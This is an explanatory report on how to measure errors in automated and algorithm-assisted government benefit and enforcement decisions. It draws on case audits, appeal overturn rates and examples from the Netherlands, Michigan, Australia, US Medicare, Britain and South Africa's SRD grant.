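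The auditors could not verify the accuracy rates for two of the four years they examined because the Board had lost the original data. The Board tried to reconstruct the figures from old memos and emails, but the results did not match the rates it had reported. One official calculated the rate, and nobody checked the work. The Board also did not track whether judges corrected the errors that reviewers found, so it is hard to know whether the programme was helping anyone.

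### Disability assessments nobody could check

The Dutch employee insurance agency, UWV, has a different problem with its case audits. It decides claims for the WIA, a disability benefit for employees who have been ill for two years. A doctor assesses what the person can still do, a labour expert estimates lost earnings, and a third official sets the amount. They work with more than ten IT systems, some of them outdated, and often retype information from one into another. For years, the module for calculating previous wages displayed warnings to check details that did not need checking, because nobody had updated the warnings when the rules changed.

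UWV expects 95% of assessments to be correct. *Fouten bij WIA-uitkeringen* (2025), a report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), gives the results of the agency's quality checks.

| Year | Correct | Undetermined | Wrong | Assessments checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 87% | 8% | 5% | 2,376 |
| 2020 | 51% | 18% | 31% | 723 |
| 2021 | 42% | 29% | 29% | 183 |
| 2022 | 37% | 29% | 34% | 240 |
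| 2023 | 52% | 25% | 23% | 114 |
| 2024 | 63% | 23% | 14% | 132 |

The failure rate seems to have risen almost sevenfold by 2022 and then more than halved, but the Algemene Rekenkamer warns against comparing the years. During the pandemic, UWV moved its usual checkers to other work. A national team took over and examined far fewer assessments, all for claimants who received the benefit. The samples for 2023 and 2024 contained too many assessments from one type of office. The auditors still found the increase worrying, and other evidence supports their concern. UWV estimates that it used the wrong previous wage in about 13% of the 252,081 new benefits it awarded from 2020 to 2024, which left at least 16,385 people underpaid.

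The apparent improvement since 2022 is less certain. Even if the 132 assessments in 2024 had been a random sample, the Wilson interval for the failure rate would run from about 9% to 21%. For 2023 it would run from 16% to 31%, so the two overlap.

The undetermined cases, in which the doctor or labour expert wrote too little for the checker to follow the reasoning, are a bigger difficulty. These assessments may be right, but nobody can tell from the file. If all the undetermined assessments in 2024 were wrong, the failure rate would be 37% instead of 14%. If an agency left these cases out of its figures, its failure rate could fall just because its record-keeping got worse.

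Despite these results, the errors continued until 2024. UWV's finance department wrote in 2020 that production was taking priority over quality, but the agency and the minister concentrated on reducing the waiting list. They were also falsely reassured by a high official rate of lawful payments. That rate came from a sample of payments, mostly to people already on the benefit, so it included few new assessments. Claimants did not object more often either, probably because they could hardly check such a complicated calculation.

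By March 2026, UWV planned to re-examine 51,000 files for errors in previous wages, according to Algemene Rekenkamer's *Fouten bij WIA-uitkeringen* (2026), a presentation to the Dutch Senate. It was not feasible to correct the other errors or the assessments that nobody can check.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency reopened tens of thousands of decisions instead of reviewing a sample. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud and assess penalties. The program made some findings alone, and an investigator took over in other cases.

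The state's Auditor General first audited the system. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the Auditor General told the agency to explain more clearly to people why it was accusing them of fraud. The advice was useful, but the scale of the errors became clear only when staff re-examined individual cases.

The most quoted figure is that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) traces it to a review of only some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of a much larger review that the agency finished the following year.

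| Fraud findings that nobody appealed | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by the computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | About 70% |

Dale (2023), a letter from the agency's director, still cited the 93% figure more than six years after the fuller results. For findings that the computer made alone, 85% is the better figure.

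Investigators seem to have made a difference, since the agency reversed their findings about half as often as those made without an investigator. However, the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, and those cases may have had stronger evidence from the start. The review also reversed more than two in five of the investigators' findings. MiDAS therefore provides some evidence that human involvement helps in fraud cases, but very little that it is a sufficient safeguard.

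A person whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, people in most reversed cases had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The 85% failure rate applies to findings of fraud, which carried heavy penalties. The rate for the underlying overpayments was presumably lower.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's earlier announcement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter. Someone who earned nothing for six weeks and then found a job could appear to have hidden earnings during the weeks without work, much as in Australia's Robodebt scheme. The reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer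 supplied weekly figures, which employers were often reluctant to do, so some reversals may reflect a lack of proof. Another 15% depended on new information that staff obtained by contacting the claimant, and an audit of the existing files alone would have missed those.

The review covered only findings of fraud, so it could not measure how much fraud MiDAS had missed. It also left out 4,955 cases that people had already resolved through appeals.

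Some of those affected had sued the agency in 2015, in *Bauserman*, because the state had seized wages and tax refunds without a fair process. According to State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court let the case continue in 2019, but only for people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, and in 2022 it allowed them to seek damages. A judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

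Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that about 3,000 people were part of the settlement. The agency's own review had reversed roughly 44,000 findings, so the number of successful litigants would have greatly understated the number of mistakes.

### Audits of the tools themselves

System audits can find faults that reviews of individual files would miss. The 2022 Dutch audit used a framework that the Netherlands Court of Audit had developed the year before, because the government had no basic requirements of its own for algorithms. Three systems passed. One judged whether people were medically fit to drive, one matched traffic fines to number plates, and one checked benefit payments.

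The other six failed for various reasons. The police did not check for bias in a system that predicted where crime would occur. The identity documents office assessed passport photographs with an algorithm developed by an outside organisation, and could not independently verify that it worked properly. If it rejected more photographs of people with darker skin, for example, the office might not have known.

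The two-thirds failure rate in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) should not be generalized to all Dutch government algorithms, because the auditors chose the nine partly for their impact on the public and the risk of irresponsible use. Concentrating on these algorithms was a sensible use of limited staff. The auditors also warned that switching an algorithm off has risks. When one agency did so, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

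More recent Dutch reviews have found basic errors and missing evidence. In February 2026 justice inspectors reported on the tools that the probation service used in about 44,000 cases a year to assess the risk of reoffending. Courts use these assessments when deciding on sentences and early release. According to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026), since 2018 one tool, Oxrec, had applied the formula for convicted people to suspects and the formula for suspects to convicted people. Oxrec also relied on old data about Swedish prisoners and ignored serious psychological problems. In most cases it underestimated the risk.

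The inspectors found that the system was wrong 20% of the time, and the service stopped using it. That figure is hard to compare with other failure rates because it could refer to miscalculated scores or to predictions that turned out to be false. A probation officer would have struggled to notice the swapped formulas in a single case, since both produce a plausible score. Anyone who compared the software with its specification could have found the mistake much sooner.

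The Dutch police use iTrechter to search for suspicious patterns in data from sensors such as number-plate cameras. In May 2026, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, the Algemene Rekenkamer's annual audit of the justice ministry, reviewed how a motorway police team used the system. Officers choose which alerts to follow up, and an alert alone is not enough for them to use their legal powers.

The auditors tested the system against 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. A prosecutor has to approve each search profile, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the police had not carried out a legally required data protection assessment, and the software was so old that it could fail beyond repair. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of answers to parliament, adds that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination.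 For about half the profiles examined, they had not explicitly justified their need for the personal data.

The police could not properly demonstrate to the auditors that all the IT behind iTrechter was secure, partly because some of it was too old for them to show that it met current security principles. They also did not track what alerts led to, so nobody could establish how many alerts officers had followed up or how many had produced a useful result. A case audit of iTrechter would therefore have been impossible, even though it did fairly well in a system audit. Agencies need to record outcomes before an audit begins if they want to know how often their software is wrong.

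The algorithm in Australia's aged-care assessment system still appears to have no independent failure rate. The Australian National Audit Office lists the system, including the algorithm, only as something it could audit, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation did not test the algorithm's accuracy.

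## Appeal overturn rates

Without an audit, the best available evidence on Australia's aged-care algorithm comes from the reviews that older people have asked for. An overturn rate summarises the results of such challenges:

appeal overturn rate = appealed decisions changed in the person's favour ÷ appeals decided

To interpret an overturn rate, an agency also needs the appeal rate, which is the number of decisions people appealed divided by the number they could have appealed. An appeal may be an internal review or a hearing before an independent tribunal, and each stage should have its own rate. Mistakes that officials correct at the internal stage never appear in the tribunal's figures.

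### The aged-care reviews

*Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* (Liao) reports that people made 989 requests for internal review of aged-care decisions after the tool became mandatory in November 2025. The department had finalised 606 of them by early June 2026. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and the department found that 102 had no legal standing.

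| Denominator | Requests | Share varied or set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on the merits | 224 | 59% |
| All finalised | 606 | 22% |
| All received | 989 | 13% |

The 59% rate covers only cases in which a reviewer considered the substance. Someone deciding whether to ask for a review might find the 22% rate more useful, because it also includes the many requests that end before that point. The 13% rate is of little use for now because it counts 383 unfinished requests as failures.

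The four published outcomes total 541, which leaves 65 finalised requests unexplained. If the department had considered all 65 on the merits and affirmed the decisions, the 59% rate would fall to 46%. If it had changed all 65 decisions, the rate would rise to 68%.

People may have withdrawn their appeals because an official fixed the problem informally, or because they were too ill or tired to continue. A "varied" decision might not favour the older person, so at most 132 decisions could count as overturned under the definition above.

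Early figures can be even less reliable. According to *Aged care assessment failures escalate as review requests surge*, a press release from The Nationals, an opposition party, people had made 414 review requests by 23 January 2026 and the department had resolved two. An overturn rate based on those two could only have been 0%, 50% or 100%.

Requests for review have risen sharply. In all of 2024-25, under the old system, there were 170 according to Liao, or 178 according to SBS News. The new tool may well produce more bad results, but assessors also can no longer settle disputes with an override, and many families have learned from press coverage that they can ask for a review.

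### Who appeals

Suppose that claimants appeal 3,000 of the invented agency's 30,000 refusals and a tribunal overturns 1,500.

1,500 ÷ 3,000 = 50% of appeals

1,500 ÷ 30,000 = 5% of refusals

The tribunal overturned half of the 3,000 refusals that people appealed, but nobody has checked the other 27,000. These figures don't justify a newspaper report that half of all the agency's refusals are wrong, or a reply from the agency that 95% are right. If all the unappealed refusals were right, at most 1,500 refusals would be wrong. If they were wrong as often as the tribunal overturned the others, the total would be 15,000. Unlike appeals, a random audit can narrow that range.

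People who appeal differ from those who don't. A claimant first has to suspect that something is wrong, which is difficult if the letter contains only a total or if she doesn't know that software took part. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) write in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* that many Americans on low incomes cannot pay a lawyer, that free legal services have very limited capacity, and that an appeal can involve confusing paperwork and time away from work or from caring for relatives.

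Delay discourages people from appealing, especially when the sum at stake is small or they expect to find work before the hearing. People with an adviser are more likely to appeal, and advisers with too many clients take the strongest cases. This tends to make the overturn rate higher than the error rate for all refusals. But some of the most obvious errors never reach a tribunal, because the people affected did not notice them or could not face an appeal.

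Michigan reviewed fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed about 70% of them, which is the clearest evidence that people who don't appeal may still have good cases.

Making appeals easier can lower the overturn rate and still help claimants. Suppose an agency put a link in every refusal letter that let people appeal in two minutes. Appeals might rise from 3,000 to 10,000, and overturned refusals from 1,500 to 2,500. The overturn rate would fall from 50% to 25%, although 1,000 more people would get their benefit. A manager with a target for reducing the overturn rate could meet it this way, but could also meet it by settling every strong case before the hearing.

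### Reasons for an overturn

A tribunal may overturn a decision that was reasonable when the official made it, for example because the claimant has found a doctor's letter that the official never saw. In some systems the reviewer also considers the claimant's current condition, and an older person's health can get much worse while she waits. British benefits tribunals must decide on the circumstances at the time of the original decision, though they can accept new evidence of those circumstances.

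A tribunal may also overturn a decision without finding a mistake, because it weighs the same facts differently under a standard such as reasonable excuse. An agency that wants to learn from appeals therefore has to record why each one succeeded. The invented agency's 1,500 overturned refusals might divide as follows.

| Main reason for the overturn | Refusals | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | 600 | Ask for that evidence on the application form |
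| Changed circumstances | 150 | Shorten the wait |
| Error visible in the original file | 450 | Find out why the official missed it |
| Wrong rule or faulty data in the software | 200 | Correct it and search for other cases |
| Different judgement on a standard | 100 | Compare with other tribunal decisions |

On these figures, 650 overturned refusals, about 22% of appeals and 2% of refusals, contained an error that the agency could have found without hearing from the claimant again. The 600 cases with new evidence still deserve attention, because an official may have failed to ask an obvious question. If hundreds of people produce the same kind of letter only on appeal, the form probably doesn't make clear that the letter matters.

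A refusal can be wrong even if the appeal against it fails. A claimant may miss the hearing or not know which fact to mention. Some lose because the reviewer has no power to consider the point that would have helped them.

### Medicare Advantage

Some of the most detailed figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide health cover under the US government's Medicare programme. Insurers often require doctors to get approval, called prior authorisation, before treating a patient. These figures are only a rough guide to appeals against benefits offices, because the decisions are made by insurers, who save money by refusing, rather than by public officials.

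In 2025, the latest year with data, the largest insurers denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the denials that patients or doctors appealed, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. The government did not require insurers to publish the number of appeals, so there is no appeal rate for 2025. An insurer that reports an overturn rate of 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

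In 2024, the latest year with a reported appeal rate, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests, or 7.7% of nearly 53 million, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 0.093

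Appeals changed about 9% of denials, or roughly 380,000. Another 3.6 million denials were not appealed, and nobody knows how many of those an appeal would have changed. The appeal rate has risen from 7.5% in 2019 but is still low for a process that succeeds four times out of five. Instead of appealing, some patients presumably accepted another treatment, and some doctors may have sent a new request.

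The 2025 figure of 67% covers standard requests to six large insurers, weighted by the number of people they insure, while the earlier figure of 80.7% covers the whole market and includes partial successes. The fall therefore does not show that insurers became less willing to change their decisions.

The design of the appeal probably affects the rate as well. In Medicare Advantage, a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its own denial. Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces have no such automatic step. Insurers overturned 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid and 43% in the marketplaces. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers may look harder at an appeal when they know an outsider will review any denial they uphold.

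This explanation only partly accounts for the differences between insurers. Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage but 54% in the marketplaces. But UnitedHealth overturned 81% in Medicaid, which lacks the automatic outside review. KFF notes that a high overturn rate may mean that the insurer should have approved the request at first or that the doctor had left out a required document.

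### Disability benefits in Britain

Britain has unusually good tribunal data on Personal Independence Payment, a benefit for people with a disability or long-term illness. According to the Department for Work and Pensions, by 2019 claimants had appealed about 10% of its decisions on the benefit and tribunals had overturned about 5% of all decisions, which implies that about half of the appeals succeeded. But the Ministry of Justice's tribunal statistics for that period put claimants' success rate at nearly three-quarters.

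Both figures were accurate. The tribunal statistics covered only appeals that a judge decided at a hearing, and many appeals ended before then. Some claimants withdrew. In other cases, officials reviewed the file and changed the decision in the claimant's favour, which did not count as a tribunal overturn. The department tended to quote the 5% figure, while its critics tended to quote the higher one.

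Scotland, which now runs its own disability benefits, also publishes figures for re-determination, the stage before the tribunal. In 2024-25 the Scottish Government received 36,020 requests for re-determination, 29,505 of them about Adult Disability Payment, and recorded 6,865 appeals. A success rate at the Scottish tribunal would therefore describe a small group who were willing to continue, mostly after two refusals. If officials got better at re-determinations, fewer of the easiest cases would reach the tribunal, and its overturn rate might fall even if first decisions had not improved.

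### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

The high overturn rates in the American and British examples at least show that an appeal can change a decision. By contrast, South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant has a very large number of appeals, and almost none succeed.

The government introduced the grant in May 2020, during the pandemic, for adults aged 18 to 59 who had no other support. It now pays R370 (about US$23) a month to roughly 8.5 million people.

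#### The automated checks

People apply online to the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA), and software checks whether they have other money. It searches government databases on population, tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also checks with banks how much the applicant received that month. An applicant who received more than R624 doesn't qualify.

Twala's (2025) Pretoria High Court ruling in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* describes how both checks go wrong. People stay on the databases after they stop receiving unemployment insurance or student aid. The bank check counts every deposit as income, including loans and money the applicant is holding for a relative. SASSA called this check a "blunt instrument" in its own reports. If the two checks conflict, the bank check prevails.

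When the government tightened the rules in April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million within a month. The bank check can explain only part of this fall, because the new rules also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 and allowed only online applications. The limit rose to R624 after another court case.

#### An appeal on the same information

A refused applicant had 90 days to appeal online to a tribunal of independent professionals. But regulation 6(c) barred appellants from submitting any evidence or information that they had not given SASSA when they applied, and the application form had no place for extra documents. An applicant whose brother had lent her R700 could not send the tribunal a letter from him. The tribunal would assess her using the same deposit data as the software and would probably reach the same result.

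In September 2024 the Department of Social Development put the success rate of roughly 10 million appeals at about 2%, according to The Citizen's *SRD grant Sassa turns down 10 million appeals*. John Mokoele, the department's director of social assistance appeals, attributed the low rate to better data checks. He added that most appellants "now realise that even appealing may not yield positive results".

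Many people had also waited a long time. In a 2022 parliamentary reply published by the People's Assembly, the minister reported that the tribunal had received about 3.6 million appeals over the grant and decided about 516,000, or one in seven.

#### The High Court ruling

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, challenged the rules in 2023. The government conceded in court that the appeal was too narrow and should allow further evidence and a complete rehearing. The Treasury then relied on this wider appeal, which did not yet exist, as the remedy for people the bank check had wrongly excluded.

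Judge Twala ruled against the government on 23 January 2025. He removed the word "not" from regulation 6(c), so that appellants could submit new evidence. He thought this was insufficient because applicants would still face a long delay between applying and winning an appeal, so he also declared invalid the regulations that authorised the database and bank checks, and held that only regular payments count as income. Under the ruling, SASSA would have to accept applications at its offices.

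The judge accepted that a programme of this size needs protection against fraud, and he let SASSA keep asking applicants how they support themselves. He objected to checks that the government knew were inaccurate, and he called it "absurd" to expect applicants to update the government's own databases. He also found that the checks served to keep the number of recipients down. That finding about motive is harder to assess than the evidence of errors, and the Treasury maintains that it wanted only to exclude people who do not qualify.

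The order also required the government to plan for raising the grant and the income limit, and to deal with delayed payments to people it had already approved.

#### The Supreme Court of Appeal

Judge Twala gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Treasury argued that the wider relief could cost up to R139 billion a year and that the High Court had interfered with decisions that belong to government. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that counsel for SASSA acknowledged that outdated databases can wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have their information corrected. He said that with about 15 million people on the system, human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis".

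Jason Brickhill, for the two organisations, told the court that people lodge a million appeals a month and that the tribunal refuses 99% of them. He called this a "massive red flag" (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The Global Center on AI Governance, which intervened to assist the court, argued that people who are automatically refused survival support must be given individual reasons they can understand. The court reserved judgment and appears not to have ruled yet.

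The government could offer an innocent explanation for the 1%. An online appeal takes little effort, and SASSA checks eligibility every month, so the same person can be refused and appeal repeatedly. Many appellants may really have more than R624. Easy appeals would lower the overturn rate, as with the link in the invented agency's letters.

This explanation is not very convincing, because both sides accept that the databases are unreliable, and SASSA's counsel says the tribunal verifies their information. An applicant may be able to get an old student record removed, but not the record of a real deposit. To win, she would have to explain the deposit to someone with the power to accept her explanation.

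It is unclear how many refusals are wrong. The two organisations cited a 2021 report that estimated a false rejection rate of 35%, and Brickhill told the appeal court that the figure might be as high as 33%. The 2021 estimate assumed that unemployment data were one to two years out of date when people were often changing jobs, so it is much weaker evidence than an audit of cases. But even if only one appellant in twenty had a good case, an effective tribunal would overturn about five times as many refusals as this one does.

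SASSA could test the tribunal by drawing 400 dismissed appeals at random, asking the appellants for bank statements and explanations, and having independent assessors decide the cases again. The low overturn rate would look reasonable if the assessors found that four of the 400 appellants qualified, but if they found 60, the appeal process would be at fault.

The argument about administrative paralysis is serious, since nobody could hold a million hearings a month, but checking whether a R700 deposit was a loan doesn't require a hearing. If officials spent ten minutes on each of 12 million appeals a year, the work would take two million hours, or about 1,250 full-time staff working 1,600 hours each. That cost is substantial, but it would probably fall once SASSA stopped refusing the same person every month for the same reason.

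### What an appeal needs to correct mistakes

Most importantly, the appellant must be able to introduce facts the software did not consider. Landau and colleagues argue that an automated system's criteria must never replace those in the law. If the legal test is whether treatment is medically necessary, for instance, the patient must be able to rely on any relevant fact, even if the system has no field for it.

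New evidence is of limited use if the reviewer must apply the same formula, as seems to be the case in Australia's aged-care reviews. Their 59% overturn rate may therefore provide much evidence about recording mistakes but very little about the algorithm.

Appellants also need to know what to dispute. An applicant told only that her income is too high has almost nothing to answer, but if she is told that she received R700 on 3 March, she knows which deposit to explain. Landau and colleagues recommend telling people that an automated system was used and what they must show to contest the result. The agency should keep each version of the software so that it can reproduce the decision later from the same inputs. They would not let contractors use trade secrecy to block a challenge. Most claimants will never read a model's documentation, but their advisers may need it, particularly if many clients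 have the same problem.

The contrast between Medicare Advantage and the other American programmes suggests that reviewers' independence matters too. But South Africa's tribunal members came from outside both SASSA and the department, and they still refused nearly everyone. Reviewers who can see only the agency's data are in much the same position as the agency, even if they are independent of it.

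Finally, the agency has to apply what it learns to people who did not appeal. In the invented agency, 200 appeals succeeded because of a wrong rule or faulty data in the software. If people affected by those faults appealed at the usual rate of 10%, and all of them won, about 1,800 others were affected but did not appeal. The agency could search its files for them, correct the software and reopen their refusals. An agency that corrects only the 200 decisions will go on making the same mistake, much as the Australian government continued Robodebt after tribunals had ruled against individual debts.

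Landau and colleagues also want agencies to monitor the number and nature of challenges, because a high rate may reveal a flaw. A falling rate is harder to interpret. Mokoele said that claimants in South Africa had concluded that appealing may achieve nothing. If claimants believe this, an agency will receive fewer appeals even if its decisions have not improved.

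## Reading the three measures together

The invented agency can combine its figures for the three measures to estimate how many people it wrongly refused and never paid, which it could not do from any one measure alone. The calculation assumes that every change made by an official or on appeal corrected a real error, and that the auditors and the tribunal applied the same standard.

### Following the errors

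Appeals alone show only that between 5% and 95% of the refusals were wrong. The tribunal overturned 1,500 of the 30,000 refusals and upheld another 1,500. Nobody tested the other 27,000, so they could all have been right or all have been wrong.

The audit puts the share at 12%, or 3,600 refusals. To find out how often the software was wrong, the agency adds the 1,000 wrong recommendations that officials changed before any letter went out:

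3,600 + 1,000 = 4,600 wrongly recommended refusals

Officials caught 1,000 of these, appeals corrected 1,500, and 2,100 were never corrected. The table carries the audit's margin of error through the calculation.

| Invented agency | Low estimate | Best estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals issued | 2,750 | 3,600 | 4,670 |
| Wrong recommendations | 3,750 | 4,600 | 5,670 |
| Caught by officials | 27% | 22% | 18% |
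| Corrected on appeal | 40% | 33% | 26% |
| Never corrected | 1,250 (33%) | 2,100 (46%) | 3,170 (56%) |

Even on the low estimate, officials caught only about a quarter of the software's errors. They did about twice as well in the planted-error test, perhaps because planted errors were easier to spot, so the 22% figure is probably the better guide to ordinary work.

The agency can also check whether review makes a difference. Suppose 216 of the 400 audited refusals had real review and the other 184 did not. If 14 of the first group and 34 of the second were wrong, the failure rates would be 6% and 18%. Officials might have given more attention to files that were easier to get right, so the gap wouldn't prove that review prevented errors. But if the two rates were the same, the agency would have good reason to doubt that its reviews were achieving much.

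### When the assumptions fail

The auditors saw only the original files, so they would have found no error in a refusal that the tribunal overturned because of new evidence. If 600 of the 1,500 overturned refusals rested on new evidence, as in the earlier breakdown, only 900 appeals corrected errors that the auditors would count. The number of software errors never corrected then rises from 2,100 to 2,700, or 59% of the total. Also excluding the 250 refusals overturned because of changed circumstances or a different judgement raises it to 2,950, or 64%.

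The 600 people with new evidence were still entitled to the benefit, and others with similar evidence may never have appealed. So 2,700 is an estimate of uncorrected official errors, and the number of people who lost money they were entitled to could be a good deal higher.

Some overrides may also have been mistakes. If only half were right, the software made 4,100 wrong recommendations and officials caught 500 of them, or 12%. The agency could audit a sample of overrides to find out how many were right.

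None of these figures includes wrong grants, which claimants have no reason to appeal. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, 2026) describes a British check of 47 decisions to grant asylum. Home Office staff thought 37 of them lacked enough evidence for a decision and were therefore likely to be incorrect. The check was small, but an agency that looked only at refusals and appeals would have missed the problem.

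### Schemes that combine the measures

American unemployment insurance comes closest to publishing the joined calculation. Since 2001, states have audited random samples of refused claims. According to the US Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, each state samples 150 refusals a year on each of three grounds: past earnings, the reason the job ended, and other conditions such as looking for work. Investigators also gather new facts, so they can find some errors not visible in the file.

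The scheme's improper denial rate covers all wrong refusals in the sample, while its adjusted rate excludes those the agency or an appeal corrected before the audit of the case finished. In the invented agency, the equivalent figures would be 12% and 7%. In a specimen state report from the US Department of Labor, the rates for refusals based on past earnings are 11.6% and 10.6%, each with a margin of error of about six percentage points. Because states are expected to finish auditing most cases within 90 days, and the adjusted rate misses any appeal that succeeds after that audit closes, it probably understates how many errors appeals eventually correct.

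*Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023), by the workers' rights organisation NELP, gives national improper denial rates for 2020 of 17.7%, 10.3% and 13.1% for the three types of denial. In New Mexico, 45% of denials over past earnings were improper. One weakness of the audits is that investigators often don't hear from the claimant. In the 2024 figures, 41% to 56% of cases had no claimant interview, depending on the type of denial.

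Medicare Advantage data allow a rough version of the same calculation for 2019. According to KFF, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials that year and won more than eight in ten of those appeals, so appeals changed about 6% of denials. From those figures alone, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 6% to more than 98%. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) reports an audit of 250 randomly chosen denials by 15 of the largest insurers during one week in June 2019. It estimates that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

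The error rate was therefore far below the overturn rate, as one would expect if people mostly appeal strong cases. But even if every successful appeal corrected an error of the kind the auditors counted, roughly half of the wrongful denials were never reversed. The share never reversed was probably higher, because some appeals succeeded only after a doctor sent in a missing document.

A newer Medicare pilot, WISeR, ties contractors' payment to similar measures. Since January 2026, contractors in six states have used tools such as AI to decide whether certain treatments meet Medicare's rules, and they earn a share of the savings from refusals. The *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires a clinician to review every refusal. CMS audits accuracy, and contractors can lose their payment for a refusal if an appeal succeeds.

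That last safeguard is weak if few people appeal. KFF reports that in 2022 patients and doctors appealed 6.4% of refusals under Medicare's older approval schemes and won 28.7% of those appeals. At those rates, contractors would lose payment on less than 2% of refusals through appeals, so the audits matter a great deal. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, already alleges that the pilot refuses too many requests. The agency's reply that clinicians make all the refusals doesn't settle whether it refuses too many, but published audit results might.

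### Combinations worth investigating

Agencies without enough data for the full calculation can still learn something from how the measures combine.

| Combination | Possible explanations | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| High documented review share, high audit failure rate | Officials complete the record but miss errors | Time per case and planted errors |
| Low audit failure rate, high overturn rate | Auditors are lenient, or appellants bring new evidence | The reason for each overturn |
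| Low overturn rate, low appeal rate | Decisions are good, or people with strong cases don't appeal | A random audit of unappealed refusals |
| Low overturn rate, high appeal rate | Many appeals are weak, or the tribunal can't consider new facts | Fresh decisions on a sample of failed appeals |
| Low documented review share, low audit failure rate | The software is accurate, or most cases are simple | The failure rate in unusual cases |

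The Board of Veterans' Appeals fits the second row of the table, and South Africa's grant fits the fourth. Each combination has both an innocent and a worrying explanation, so the table is more useful for deciding what to check next than for judging an agency.

### Better figures without better decisions

Managers can improve all three measures without making any decision more accurate. The documented review share is the easiest to improve, because officials can paste in template reasons or have a language model write them. British inspectors found that some asylum caseworkers had used ChatGPT and Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. An agency should therefore publish the share of refusals with real review next to the documented share. The invented agency would report 54% with real review and 90% with documented review.

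Lenient auditors lower the failure rate. If the invented agency's auditors had failed only the 36 refusals that both thought were wrong, the rate would have fallen from 12% to 9%. The estimate of uncorrected errors would have dropped from 2,100 to 1,200, though nobody would have received any more money. To check for leniency, the agency could report the share of audited refusals that passed but that a tribunal later overturned because of an error visible in the file. It could also have outsiders audit some of the same cases.

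Discouraging appeals reduces the number of refusals that a tribunal overturns. If a longer form halved the invented agency's appeals, and the tribunal still overturned half of those it heard, it would overturn 750 refusals instead of 1,500. The agency could announce that tribunals had overturned only 2.5% of its refusals, down from 5%, but 2,850 errors would now go uncorrected. The appeal rate would reveal the change, especially alongside an audit of refusals that nobody appealed.

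Settling strong appeals early lowers the tribunal's overturn rate. Suppose the agency concedes 900 of the 1,500 winning appeals before the hearing. The tribunal then decides 2,100 appeals and overturns 600, so its overturn rate falls from 50% to 29%. Claimants benefit from the shorter wait, and an agency should not be discouraged from settling. But it should also publish the share of challenged refusals that changed at any stage, which would still be 50%.

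The Home Office's *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?* similarly follows claims to their latest outcome. For claims made between 2007 and 2020, the grant rate was on average 21 percentage points higher at the latest decision than at the first.

### Targets in British asylum casework

The inspection of asylum casework is probably the best recent evidence of how targets affect decisions. The Home Office wanted at least 75% of decisions to be satisfactory, but none of its main decision-making units met that target. Managers raised the productivity targets in July 2025 anyway. In a survey of 252 caseworkers, 84% thought senior managers prioritised quantity, and 2% thought they prioritised quality.

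Interview quality also declined. Most caseworkers said the standard two hours was not enough, and inspectors found files in which caseworkers had asked applicants to limit their answers. Between October 2024 and June 2025, about 18% of completed interviews required another one, compared with 2% in the 2021 inspection, when interviews had no time limit. The repeat interviews therefore used up some of the time saved by keeping the first ones short. The Home Office told the inspectors that it had allowed longer interviews since November 2024. The inspectors also blamed rushed recruitment and short training, so targets were not the only cause.

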